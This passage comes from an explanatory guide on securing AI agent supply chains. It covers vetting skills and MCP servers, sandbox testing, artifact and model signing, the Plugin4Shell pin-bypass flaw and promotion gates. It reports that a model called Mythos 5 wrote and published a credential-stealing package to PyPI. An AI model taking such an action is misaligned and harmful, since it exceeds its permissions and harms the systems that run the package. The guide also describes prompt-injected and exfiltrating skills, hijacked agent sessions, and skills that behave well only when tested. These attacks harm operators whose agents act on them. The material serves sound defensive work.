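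According to Sequoia Capital, AIR found 925 live skills that relied on dead links, registered those links and took control of about 134,000 agents. Like the 26,000, this much larger figure is AIR's own claim. Reviewers face the same risk Salesforce did with its expired domain, because a link that was safe last year may have a new owner now.

### Packages the agent chose or invented

The agent may also bring in a package that no person selected. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a case that Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an active session of an AI coding assistant at a software provider, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package on PyPI. Once installed, the package stole source code, secrets stored in repositories and tokens for the provider's GitHub accounts.

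The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself). It spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories and poisoned a package that the company published under its own name, which caused a second infection. A developer reviewing that second package would have seen the correct publisher. The mistake had happened earlier, when somebody or something treated the assistant's recommendation as a check.

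Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for the next agent to request it, without ever touching the agent's session. This is called slopsquatting, and it is worth an attacker's effort only if the same invented name keeps coming up. Qi and colleagues found that models strongly favor certain tool names. Models may well favor certain package names in a similar way.

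An agent can also publish malware under an unregistered name itself. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package, so it wrote a package with that name that stole credentials and published it on PyPI. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, so a count of systems reached can include machines that run new code to inspect it. AIR's count may also include such machines.

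A package's existence is therefore no evidence that the agent remembered it correctly. Trent recommends sending all installations through an internal proxy or limiting them to a list of allowed packages. The agent can still suggest a new package, but the installation fails until a person has looked at it.

### A vetting procedure

The shop's operator has found an invoice skill that looks suitable and first needs to identify its publisher, starting outside the marketplace. If the skill claims to come from the maker of the shop's accounting software, the operator goes to that company's own website and follows its link to the repository. The names have to match exactly, because getpaperclipai looks plausible to anyone who hasn't just seen paperclipai. An account created last week is a reason for suspicion. Stars and install counts are weak evidence, because AIR borrowed its stars and the skills.sh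 attacker had a trending skill within days.

Next, the reviewer has to read everything in the skill's directory, including scripts, hidden files and documents that the agent opens only in special cases, and check whether each instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. A skill that lays out invoices, for example, doesn't need access to SSH keys or a new program from an unknown site. If the skill contains compiled code or an archive that nobody can read, the operator can ask for the source or refuse the skill.

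While reading, the reviewer lists every web page, repository, package or other remote content that the skill tells the agent to fetch. Somebody then has to find out who controls each address and whether its contents can change. The safest option is to save a reviewed copy inside the skill and remove the link. This would have stopped AIR's skill, because the agent would have kept reading the genuine documentation. The shop has to refresh the copy when it becomes outdated.

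The operator then runs the skill on an isolated machine with fake customer data and credentials, and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. The run should include unusual paths through the skill, because a reviewer who tested a Paperclip skill on a machine that already had Paperclip installed would never have triggered the malicious setup document.

If these checks pass, the operator records a digest of the reviewed files. The digest must cover the whole directory, because the 11 July attack arrived in an added document, and a digest of the main file alone could have missed it. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing the files with the recorded digest before every run. This breaks skills that update themselves, though an operator may consider that an advantage. The check must also examine the actual files, which four major coding agents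 failed to do in the Plugin4Shell flaw of September 2026.

Last, the shop decides who approves updates. Skills usually stay unchanged until somebody updates them, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026), but an MCP server set to "latest" fetches the newest version every time the agent loads it. The operator should replace "latest" with a fixed version. The approver then reads what changed in each new version and repeats the isolated run. Waiting for approval delays security fixes, so the job needs a named person with time for it and a deputy for holidays.

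The result fits in a short record:

```yaml
component: invoice-layout 2.3
publisher: maker of our accounting software, linked from its own site
files_read: all 9, including scripts and reference documents
remote_fetches: 1 (currency table), replaced with a local copy
isolated_run: 12 November, no unexpected files or connections
sha256: 3fa9...c41e (whole directory)
updates: automatic updates off; Priya approves, Tom is deputy
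```

Vetting a small skill might take an hour or two, which is a lot if the skill saves ten minutes a month. Writing the skill in-house is often quicker. Larger companies can avoid repeating this work by vetting each component once and offering it to all employees through an internal marketplace. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) recommends this kind of curated source, with pinned versions and control over who may add or update skills. Trail of Bits is a security firm and suggests its own free collection, but companies can follow the advice without using it.

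### How far watching for changes helps

Digests and update reviews catch a component that starts out safe and later becomes malicious. Ox Security's *Plug and Pray* report of November 2026 suggests this is the less common case among MCP servers. Ox analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October across npm (the main JavaScript registry), PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% "were malicious in their first observed version", so there was no clean version to compare them with.

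The article doesn't state what the 82% is a share of. It most likely means 82% of the MCP servers that Ox judged malicious, because the figure appears among others about MCP servers and can't sensibly refer to all of those servers or to all the components. The article also doesn't say how many servers Ox judged malicious, so the percentage could be based on a few dozen cases or on thousands.

On that reading, watching for changes could have caught at most 18% of the malicious servers, and only the first check could have caught the rest. But fewer than 82% may have started out malicious, because "first observed" means first seen by Ox. A server that turned malicious in May would already have been malicious when Ox started looking in July. A server that stays the same while an outside page changes, as with AIR's skill, might not show up as malicious.

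Counting servers also weights them equally, regardless of how many people use each one. A component that becomes malicious after it is popular can do more harm than dozens of fakes that nobody installs. The 82% figure is therefore a good reason to spend most of the effort on the first check, but not to leave automatic updates on.

Other figures from Ox show that even a careful first check has limits. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. Of the servers, 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, so an operator can check their tool descriptions but not their code, and has to rely on restrictions on the agent to address the remaining risk.

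Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions and 16% ran code during installation or import. Among flagged skills, the corresponding shares were 26% and zero, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common such components are overall. Ox sells products for securing the software supply chain and benefits if the problem looks large, but this gives it no obvious reason to overstate one of these categories more than another.

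### What a sandbox test catches

Marketplaces with tens of thousands of skills can't have people read every file, so they use automatic scanners. Most scanners search the files for suspicious patterns, ask a language model for a verdict, or do both. Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested such scanners by disguising known malicious skills without changing what they do. The disguised skills got past most of the scanners most of the time. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe if its author expected the scan.

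The same researchers built a behavioural test called SkillDetonate. It gives the skill to an ordinary agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what happens at the operating-system level. If the agent or one of its scripts opens a file that would normally hold a secret, the sandbox supplies a marker instead of the real contents. SkillDetonate then tracks the marker through other files, programs and the model's context. It raises an alarm if marked data goes to an unapproved address, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill writes itself new instructions during the run, the agent has to carry those out too.

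Tracking where data goes reduces false alarms, because many legitimate skills read a secret, such as the password they need to log in to a cloud service. When Ji and colleagues turned off the tracking, detection hardly changed, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16%.

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 450 synthetic malicious skills, plain and disguised | 96.7% caught |
| 622 real malicious skills, plain and disguised | 87.3% caught on average |
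| 150 harmless skills, plain and disguised | 2% false alarms |

The 622 skills came from a collection of 703. Ji and colleagues left out the other 81 because they couldn't reproduce the harm in a single Linux sandbox. An operator whose staff use Macs would still have to vet such skills. Counting all 81 as misses would lower the rate to about 77%.

Most of the real malicious skills that the test missed got through because the agent read the malicious instruction and didn't follow it, which left no harmful behaviour to observe. Another model might obey the same instruction, so an operator should run the test with the agent and model that will use the skill. Other skills did nothing because the attacker's server was no longer running or an account was missing, and a few ran past the 15-minute time limit.

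AIR's skill would probably have passed a test run on its first day, when the page behind the link was still genuine. A clean run of a skill that fetches outside content covers only what the skill fetched during that run. A skill can also be written to behave well when it appears to be under test.

The false-alarm rate is the least certain of the three results. It is 2%, or three of 150 skills, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. Even that range is too narrow, because the 150 appear to be 50 harmless skills in three versions each.

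### False alarms among 10,000 skills

Suppose a marketplace tests 10,000 skills, of which 100 (1%) are malicious. At the rates from the synthetic test, SkillDetonate would flag about 97 of the malicious skills and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about a third of the 295 flagged skills would be malicious.

The proportion depends heavily on what share of skills are malicious to begin with, and published estimates of that share differ by a factor of about a hundred. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a Snyk study by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. A later analysis that Trent describes confirmed 157 among nearly 100,000, or about 0.16%. These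 studies covered different marketplaces at different times, and several of the companies involved sell protection against malicious skills.

| Share malicious | Real alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1,649 | 166 | 91% |
| 1.9% | 184 | 196 | 48% |
| 1% | 97 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.16% | 16 | 200 | 7% |

A marketplace that deleted every skill with an alarm would therefore remove many legitimate ones, and at the lowest rate, nearly all the skills it removed would be legitimate. Someone has to review the alarms instead, and at half an hour each, 295 alarms take nearly four working weeks. The test takes about two and a half minutes per skill, or almost 18 days for all 10,000 on one machine, though several machines can share the work.

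Investigating an alarm can be hard too. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents contain a script that loads its own code into another program to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. Malware does similar things, so the reviewer has to understand why the skill needs to do this. But the explanation inside the skill comes from the skill's author, who is the person under suspicion.

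At the 87% detection rate for real malicious skills, 13 of the 100 malicious skills pass, along with about 9,700 harmless ones. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 750. That is a worthwhile improvement for two and a half minutes of computing, but an attacker who keeps submitting new skills will eventually get one through.

False alarms are easier for the shop to handle than for the marketplace. If the shop tests 20 skills a year, it should expect a false alarm about once every two and a half years, so whoever approves updates has time to spend a whole afternoon on each one.

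## Signing an artifact and checking the signature

The shop approved its invoice skill by reading nine files and recording their digest. That record protects the copy the shop reviewed, but it doesn't cover the next version or help another company that hasn't seen it. A publisher's signature on each version can help in both cases. The shop needs to understand how to sign artifacts and how to check signatures, because it publishes the refund tool and installs other people's components.

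### Signing, step by step

Developers first have to settle exactly which bytes they are signing. Two JSON files with the same fields in a different order hold the same data, but their digests are unrelated. Converting line endings between Windows and Linux also changes the digest. Developers usually solve this by signing one finished archive or agreeing on a canonical form with a set order, spacing and encoding.

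If the signature covers several files, the canonical form also has to mark where each name and each file ends. Otherwise a file called `run` that contains "safe" and a file called `runs` that contains "afe" both become "runsafe", and an attacker could swap one for the other without invalidating the signature.

Next, the build server computes the digest *d* = H(*m*), where *m* is the artifact and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. It puts the digest into a short statement:

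```json
{
  "name": "refund-tool",
  "version": "1.4.2",
  "sha256": "9b1e...07d4"
}
```

The signer signs this statement rather than the digest alone. A signature on only the digest would show that the key holder endorsed the bytes, but not which tool or version they belong to. An attacker could then pass off the signed bytes of an old version, or of another tool, as refund-tool 1.4.2.

In general terms, the signature is *s* = Sign(*sk*, *t*), where *sk* is the secret key and *t* is the statement. The check is Verify(*pk*, *t*, *s*), which uses the public key *pk* and returns true or false. Ed25519, a widely used method, shows how this can work without revealing the secret key. The signer chooses a secret number *a* and publishes *A* = *aB*. Here *B* is a point on a particular curve, the same for everyone, and *aB* means *B* added to itself *a* times. Going from *a* to *A* is quick, but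 nobody knows a practical way back. For each statement, the signer also derives a fresh secret number *r* and computes:

```text
R = rB
k = H(R, A, t)
S = r + ka

signature:  (R, S)
check:      SB = R + kA
```

The sum *S* wraps around at a fixed large number, as hours do on a clock. The check works because *SB* = (*r* + *ka*)*B* = *rB* + *k*(*aB*), which is *R* + *kA*. For example, if *a* is 7, *r* is 20 and *k* is 5, then *S* is 55 and both sides equal 55*B*. The verifier sees the points *R* and *A* but not the numbers 20 and 7. Real values have about 76 digits.

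An attacker who edits the statement changes *k*, and would need *a* to find an *S* that fits the new *k*. The signer must never use the same *r* for two different statements, because anyone could then subtract one signature from the other and solve for *a*. Ed25519 avoids reusing *r* by computing it from the secret key and the statement.

Finally, the shop publishes the artifact, the statement, the signature and the identity of the signer. Users need to get the public key by a different route from the artifact, because an attacker who can replace the artifact on a download page can also replace a key published there.

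### Five checks before use

A user now has the statement, the signature, and a file *m′* labeled as version 1.4.2. The prime indicates that this may not be the file the shop signed.

| Check | Condition | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the digest | H(*m′*) equals the digest in the statement | Somebody altered or replaced the file |
| Verify the signature | Verify(*pk*, *t*, *s*) is true | Somebody replaced the file and the statement together |
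| Confirm the signer | The trust root allows this key to sign refund-tool | Somebody signed malware with a genuine key of their own |
| Compare the version | It is no older than the newest version already seen | Somebody offers an old release with a known flaw as the latest |
| Use the checked bytes | The program loads *m′* itself | Somebody swaps the file after the check |

The first condition means little until the second holds, since an attacker can write any digest into an unsigned statement.

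It is easy to leave out the check on who signed an artifact, because the program already reports success once it has verified the signature. The trust root should therefore specify which artifacts each key may sign. Suppose the shop has one key for its refund tool and another, with looser controls, for its website design. If the trust root only lists accepted keys, someone who steals the website key can use it to sign a refund tool, and the signature will be accepted.

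The version check doesn't protect a newly installed machine, which has no record of earlier versions and will accept an old one. An attacker who controls the download server can also withhold updates. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, addresses both problems by having the publisher regularly sign a short-lived list of current versions. When the list expires, the client can detect that it is missing something. The version check also blocks legitimate rollbacks. If 1.4.2 turns out to be faulty, the shop can't offer 1.4.1 again, but it can release the old code as 1.4.3 with a new signature.

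If a verifier approves a file in a shared folder and then starts it by name, someone may have replaced the file in between. The verifier should instead copy the file to a place where nobody else can write, then check and run that copy. Similarly, it should start a container image by its digest rather than by a tag such as `latest`, because the tag's owner can move it to another image.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

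Traditionally, a publisher creates one key pair and uses it for years. Verification is simple and works offline. Protecting the secret key is harder, because the release process needs access to it and nobody else should have it. A thief can sign malware with the key until somebody notices the theft. Revoking the key then raises doubts about every earlier release signed with it, unless trusted timestamps show which signatures came before the theft. A hardware device that signs without revealing the key helps, but anyone who can send it requests can still obtain signatures.

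Sigstore, an open-source project with a free public signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. When the shop releases version 1.4.2, its build job creates a new key pair and gets a token from the build platform that identifies the repository and workflow. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that connects the new public key to that identity. The job signs the package, records the signature in a public log called Rekor and discards the secret key. A person can sign the same way with an email login.

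If a user installs the package a year later, the signing certificate will have expired, so the verifier checks that it was valid at the time of the signature. That time must come from a trusted source, either the log or a separate timestamping service. The verifier also checks that the certificate comes from Fulcio and that the log contains the signature. It doesn't have to download the whole log, because the entries are the leaves of a tree of hashes. A proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries, or around 30 for a billion.

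The verifier must also specify the expected identity and the service that authenticated it. Anyone with an email account can get a certificate from Sigstore, so a check that accepts any valid certificate would accept an attacker's. For the refund tool, the expected identity is the release workflow in the shop's repository. A rule that accepts every workflow in the repository is weaker, because a developer could add one that signs any artifact.

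An attacker gains little by stealing the temporary key after the release, but one who takes over the login account or the build workflow can ask for a new certificate. An agent with permission to start the release workflow can also obtain a valid signature without having access to a key. The shop can find such a signature in the public log, but only if it watches for entries under its own identity. The log also permanently shows the email address or repository name, which a company with private projects may not want. Such a company can run its own copy of the services or keep using long-lived keys.

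### Provenance attestations and the SLSA levels

The signature on the refund tool connects a file to a signer, but the user may also want to know how the file came to exist. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what source somebody built an artifact. A simplified one for the refund tool might contain this:

```yaml
subject: refund-tool-1.4.2.tgz, sha256 9b1e...07d4
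source: lampshop/refund-tool, commit 5d0c...e1b9
workflow: release.yml
builder: the hosting company's build service
```

The verifier checks the signature as before, compares the digest under `subject` with the file's digest, and then compares the other fields with the expected values. If somebody steals the shop's registry password and uploads a package from their own laptop, they can't produce an attestation from the shop's usual builder. If a developer builds from an unfinished branch by mistake, the attestation will show the wrong commit. Both packages would pass if the process skipped the attestation or accepted one without checking its contents.

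How much to trust an attestation depends on who wrote it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that sorts builds into levels on this basis. Version 1.2 has four build levels, numbered 0 to 3.

| Build level | What it requires | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned or easy to forge | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong source |
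| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Moving from level 2 to level 3 matters for the shop because its build runs code from many outside packages. At level 2, a malicious package might be able to reach the key that signs the provenance and sign a false account of the build, whereas at level 3 the build steps have no access to that key. GitHub's documentation puts its standard build attestations at level 2 and describes how to reach level 3 with a shared, isolated workflow.

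A package can reach build level 3 even if its source code is malicious, because the build levels cover only how the package is built from that source. Version 1.2 has a separate track for how a project controls changes to its source.

### Signing a model

A large language model is usually stored as a directory with dozens of weight files, some many gigabytes each, along with configuration files and the tokenizer. Packing all this into one archive to sign it would be slow, and users would have to download everything before they could check anything.

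The model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on open-source security, uses a list instead. The signer computes a digest for each file and signs a manifest of the paths and digests:

```text
manifest = [(path1, H(file1)), (path2, H(file2)), ...]
s = Sign(sk, manifest)
```

The signature goes into a small separate file, so signing doesn't change the model files. A program can hash several files at once. If one file's digest doesn't match, the user knows which file to download again. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a 500-gigabyte model takes a little over four minutes.

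The manifest has to contain the file paths because an attacker could otherwise swap two genuine files. The verifier also has to check that every file in the manifest is in the directory and that every file in the directory is in the manifest. Without the second check, an attacker can add a program file, which some model loaders will run if they find it next to the weights.

NVIDIA has used this format since 2025 to sign the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. A company that downloads one can check the files against NVIDIA's certificate before loading them, even if a colleague has since copied them to an internal server. NVIDIA's signature does not cover a model that somebody has fine-tuned or compressed to run on smaller machines, because those changes alter the bytes of the weights. Whoever made the change has to sign the result, ideally with an attestation that names the original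 model.

### Seven checks before loading a skill

A skill could use the same kind of manifest, but an agent that loads a skill needs to know more than which files belong to it. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a format in which a skill consists of a manifest, the content and a signature over the canonical bytes of both. The manifest contains the signer's key identifier, a version number, a confidentiality label, a verification level that indicates how thoroughly somebody has examined the skill, and a list of the capabilities the skill may use. A capability might be permission to read files in one folder or to contact one server.

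The harness, which Metere calls the runtime, goes through seven steps before it reads any outside input. If any step fails, the harness records the failure and refuses the skill.

1. It parses the manifest and rejects unknown fields, missing fields and field names that could change how JavaScript objects behave.
2. It looks up the signer in the trust root and rejects a signer who isn't there.
3. It verifies the signature over the manifest and the content.
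4. It checks that the skill's confidentiality label is no higher than this signer may approve.
5. It checks that the label is no higher than the person running the agent may access.
6. It checks that the signer has the authority to give the verification level in the manifest.
7. It registers the declared capabilities with the gate that later allows or refuses the agent's calls.

Suppose someone alters the shop's invoice skill so that it also uploads files to an outside server. The third step fails because the content no longer matches the signature. If the attacker signs the altered skill with a new key, the second step fails. If the attacker signs it with a key stolen from an employee who may approve only public material, but labels the skill confidential, the fourth step fails. An attacker who has a suitable key and chooses a label the key's owner may approve can pass all seven steps. The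 gate would still block the upload if the manifest doesn't list the server, but the attacker also wrote the manifest and could have listed it there.

The seven steps don't include the version check. Metere covers it separately under the version field, which says the runtime must reject an older manifest once it has seen a newer one for the same skill. Someone who implements only the seven steps would leave the runtime open to replays of old versions. The paper also makes the verification level a mandatory field, which the first step enforces, but the sixth step supplies a default in case the field is absent, so an implementer has to choose between requiring the field and using the default.

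After loading, the skill can't change for the rest of the session unless a person approves the edit, and somebody must then verify the edited version as a new skill. This prevents the agent itself from tampering with the skill between the check and its use. Metere assumes that nobody has compromised the runtime or the operator's signing key. The paper also lists as an open problem how to handle an operator withdrawing a signer's authority during a session, because skills already loaded under that signer should be removed at once.

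The seven checks are a proposal, and the paper doesn't measure how many malicious skills they would stop or how many good ones they would refuse. Its 27,000 simulated runs test whether a log of approved actions matches the changes in a set of files. A second test, with 9,724 messages, covers the controls on actions after loading. Both tests are about what an agent does with tools, so their good results don't show that the loading checks work. Most of these checks are ordinary comparisons that a developer can test directly with inputs such as a damaged signature or an unknown key.

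### What agent registries and plugin formats require

Few of the places where agents get their components require them to be signed. The SKILL.md format that Anthropic published as an open standard in December 2025 requires a name and a description but has no signature field. When the official MCP registry opened in preview in September 2025, publishers had to prove that they controlled the GitHub account or internet domain in a server's name. They did not have to sign the server's code, which is hosted elsewhere, on registries such as npm and PyPI. Those two registries accept provenance attestations, but neither requires them for every package.

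Proof of control over a name helps against look-alikes such as getpaperclipai, because the impostor can't publish under the real organisation's name. It doesn't protect against someone taking over the real account, and the user's agent still has nothing to check when the code arrives.

The usual protection for coding-agent plugins is a pin, which fixes a plugin to one commit, a recorded snapshot of the code. A marketplace is a catalogue file that lists where the agent can fetch each plugin, often a Git repository, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that an entry can include a pin. Red Hat (2026), however, reports that Claude Code plugins have "no version pinning, no content hash", so anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever is on the repository's main branch at that moment. Both accounts can be correct if pins are optional and Red Hat describes a plugin without one. An operator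 should therefore check each plugin's catalogue entry rather than assume the marketplace has pinned it.

New formats appear often, and the quickest way to judge one is to check what its specification requires of the client, the program that installs the component. If the specification lets publishers sign bundles but doesn't require clients to reject unsigned ones, an attacker can leave the signature out. Until clients reject unsigned bundles, the shop can add its own signature. After vetting the invoice skill, it signs the reviewed copy, puts it in an internal marketplace and sets its agents to load only components signed with the shop's key.

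### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody compared

On 17 September 2026, AIR, the company behind the brand-landingpage test skill, disclosed a flaw it calls Plugin4Shell. It affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four could install a plugin pinned to a commit, but none then checked that they had received that commit.

Git identifies a commit by a digest computed from its contents, normally 40 hexadecimal characters long. A branch is a movable name for a commit, and its owner can call it almost anything. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that a branch name can look exactly like a commit's digest, and that Git then silently uses the branch.

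Suppose a marketplace reviews a plugin and pins it to the commit 5d0c...e1b9. The person who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch with that same string as its name, points it at malicious code and makes it the default branch. It has to be the default because a fresh copy of a repository starts with a local branch only for the default. The agent copies the repository and runs `git checkout` with the pinned string. Git switches to the malicious branch, but the agent reports that it has installed the plugin at the reviewed commit.

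Gemini CLI had a variant of the fault. It fetched the right commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's name for whatever it fetched last. An attacker could name a repository's default branch `FETCH_HEAD`, so that Git checked out that branch instead of the fetched commit.

The missing check takes a few lines after the copy:

```bash
git checkout --detach "$pin" || exit 1
actual=$(git rev-parse HEAD)
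if [ "$actual" != "$pin" ]; then
  echo "Refused: this is not the pinned commit" >&2
  exit 1
fi
```

`git rev-parse HEAD` returns the identifier of the commit now checked out. If Git has followed the attacker's branch, the identifier belongs to the malicious commit and differs from the pin. Comparing the identifier with the pin is the first of the five checks, with the commit identifier used as the digest.

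AIR calls the flaw zero-click because Claude Code and Codex update installed plugins in the background by default, so the victim doesn't have to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* quotes AIR's explanation that the faulty step runs again when the marketplace moves the pin to a newer commit. To reach people who already have the plugin, the attacker has to wait until the marketplace approves another version, which can be harmless, and then name the branch after it.

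The attacker also needs control of the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. A signature would help only if the attacker took over the repository without also getting the signing key, since an author who turns malicious can sign the new code. Comparing the commit with the pin works in both cases, because the reviewed version stays the same whoever controls the repository.

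AIR found the flaw in May, built working attacks on all four agents, and told the vendors in June. On 27 September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor's pages show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, 16 June | Nine release notes, none of which mentions the fix |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
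| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

The Codex entry is the best independent support for AIR's finding, since OpenAI describes the same check that AIR reported missing. The Claude Code version number rests on AIR's account and the confirmation AIR says it received from Anthropic. People who read release notes to decide whether to update would have had no reason to hurry.

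Help Net Security reports that Antigravity doesn't have the kind of plugin pinning this attack relies on. Moving to Antigravity removes the flaw, but users who relied on a pin need another way to keep a plugin at its reviewed version. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) notes in *Claude Code・Codex・GitHub Copilot・Gemini CLIに0クリックRCE「Plugin4Shell」 プラグイン更新のSHA固定を回避* that Google has continued Gemini CLI for enterprise customers, so some companies may still be running it. 三村 found no announcement that anyone had used Plugin4Shell in a real attack.

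### The dispute over Copilot

GitHub disputes that Copilot users are exposed in the way AIR describes. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub said its platform prevents anyone from creating a branch or tag that imitates a commit identifier. AIR replied that Copilot can also install plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere.

They don't seem to disagree about the facts. AIR acknowledges in its write-up that GitHub rejects such branch names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. GitHub's rule protects plugins hosted on GitHub, whichever agent installs them. It would have protected Claude Code and Codex users before their updates too, but it can't protect a Copilot user whose plugin comes from Bitbucket.

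AIR has the stronger argument, which is that the check belongs in the agent. GitHub's reference for Copilot CLI, as Digital Matters describes it, presents a pinned install as unaffected when a branch moves. That is a claim about the agent's behavior, and the agent can ensure it with one comparison, whatever the host allows. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says that customers using both were not affected. It therefore gains when competitors are unpatched, but that doesn't change how Git handles the branch name.

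Until GitHub ships a fix, a company that uses Copilot can list the repositories behind its pinned plugins and copy any from other hosts into a repository it controls. To test any agent, the company can create a harmless plugin on a self-hosted Git server, pin it, add a default branch that is named after the pin and contains a different harmless file, and then install the plugin. If the different file arrives, the agent doesn't check its pins.

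### The same fault in kas

DockerDash, which let a malicious container image steer Docker's assistant, is an obvious earlier candidate for the title AIR gave Plugin4Shell, "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". Docker fixed DockerDash in November 2025. The Git trick that Plugin4Shell uses is older than DockerDash.

kas is a tool from Siemens that collects the source code for building embedded Linux systems. Its configuration can also fix a repository to a commit, and it had the same fault. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47191* (2026) dates the advisory to 1 June 2026, three and a half months before AIR published. NVD's *CVE-2026-47191 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3 as affected. AIR had found its flaw in May, so it may well have worked independently. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2544* (2026), a copy of the advisory in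 an open vulnerability database, credits Aditya Sirish A Yelgundhalli with reporting such issues three years earlier. Siemens had then documented these attacks as out of scope, because kas had no strong integrity checks for outside repositories anyway. AIR's contribution was to find the fault in four widely used agents and show that background updates made it worse.

The kas advisory rates the flaw's severity at 2.1 out of 10, which seems oddly low given the alarm over Plugin4Shell. Both attacks require control of a repository that the victim already trusts. The score is low partly because of that requirement and the limited damage assumed in the advisory. The same fault can do more harm in a coding agent, which usually runs with its user's full permissions and may install the update unattended.

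The advisory also raises the problem that comparison with the pin doesn't stop an attacker who constructs two commits with the same identifier. This is already possible with SHA-1, so the advisory mainly concerns commit identifiers made with the newer SHA-256. Git's usual 40-character identifiers, including the pins in Plugin4Shell, have the length of SHA-1 identifiers. The attacker would have to prepare the harmless and the malicious commit together before the review, at considerable cost, and current versions of Git detect the known methods. For an important plugin, the shop can add its own SHA-256 digest of the whole directory, as it did for the invoice skill. The advisory suggests also checking signed commits or tags, or keeping a verified copy of the repository.

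GitLab lists a flaw in how kas checked signed tags, CVE-2026-47192. Under certain conditions, an attacker who controlled a repository could alter the kas configuration included from it and replace the key that kas used to check the repository's tag signature. The attacker's tag would then pass, because kas would check it against the attacker's key. The trust root must be stored where nothing being verified can change it, and a program should load it before opening the artifact.

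## Refusing to promote unsigned or unverified artifacts

Signing artifacts protects nobody unless the promotion gate rejects unsigned ones. The shop can sign every version of its refund tool and still run an unsigned one if a developer copies a file to production by hand or the check only prints a warning. Most of the work of building the gate goes into closing off ways to bypass it.

### How an unsigned artifact gets through

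| Way through | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One path has no gate | Something runs in production that the gate never logged | Let only the gate write to production and to the registry |
| The gate only warns | Logged failures, each followed by a promotion | Set a date for enforcement |
| Any signer counts | Valid signatures from people or workflows nobody recognises | Name the exact identity for each artifact |
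| The gate checks a movable label | One tag has pointed to two digests | Look up the digest once and use it from then on |
| An emergency exception stays open | Exceptions with no end date, or for a whole folder | Limit each one to a single digest and a few hours |
| Somebody rebuilds after the check | The production digest is missing from the test records | Promote the tested file itself |
| The checker passes on error | Promotions succeed while the checker is down | Refuse on any error or timeout |

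An operator can check for several of these signs at once by comparing the digests of everything in production with the gate's log. If the gate never approved a digest, that artifact reached production by another path, under a moved label, or after a rebuild.

The comparison won't reveal a gate that approves too much, so the operator has to test the gate with harmless artifacts it should refuse: one without a signature, one signed by a stranger and one with a changed byte. The operator should then disconnect the checker and submit a valid artifact, which the gate should also refuse.

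Palo Alto Networks' *Unsigned artifact push to registry detected in pipeline* describes a rule that raises a high-severity alert when somebody pushes an unsigned artifact to a registry. This helps on a promotion path that doesn't yet block unsigned artifacts, but the artifact is already in the registry when the alert arrives.

### Gaps in an admission controller's settings

Many companies run their software as containers on Kubernetes, which spreads them over a group of machines called a cluster. An admission controller reviews each request to run something before Kubernetes accepts it, so it can be the last check before production. Sigstore, the project behind the free signing service, publishes an admission controller called policy-controller.

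By default, policy-controller checks only namespaces (named divisions of a cluster) that have a particular label. If a developer creates a new namespace for the refund agent and forgets the label, the controller checks nothing in it and no error appears. In a labelled namespace, according to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, the controller rejects any image that matches no policy, unless the operator sets it to warn about or allow such images instead.

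An image has to satisfy every policy that matches it, but within one policy it needs only one of the listed keys or identities. If the shop wants signatures from both the build server and the tester, it needs a separate policy for each key, because either signature is enough when one policy lists both. A policy can also include a "static" entry that passes an image without checking any signature, meant for helper containers that nobody signs. If someone adds this entry to the policy that holds the shop's key, unsigned refund tools will pass too.

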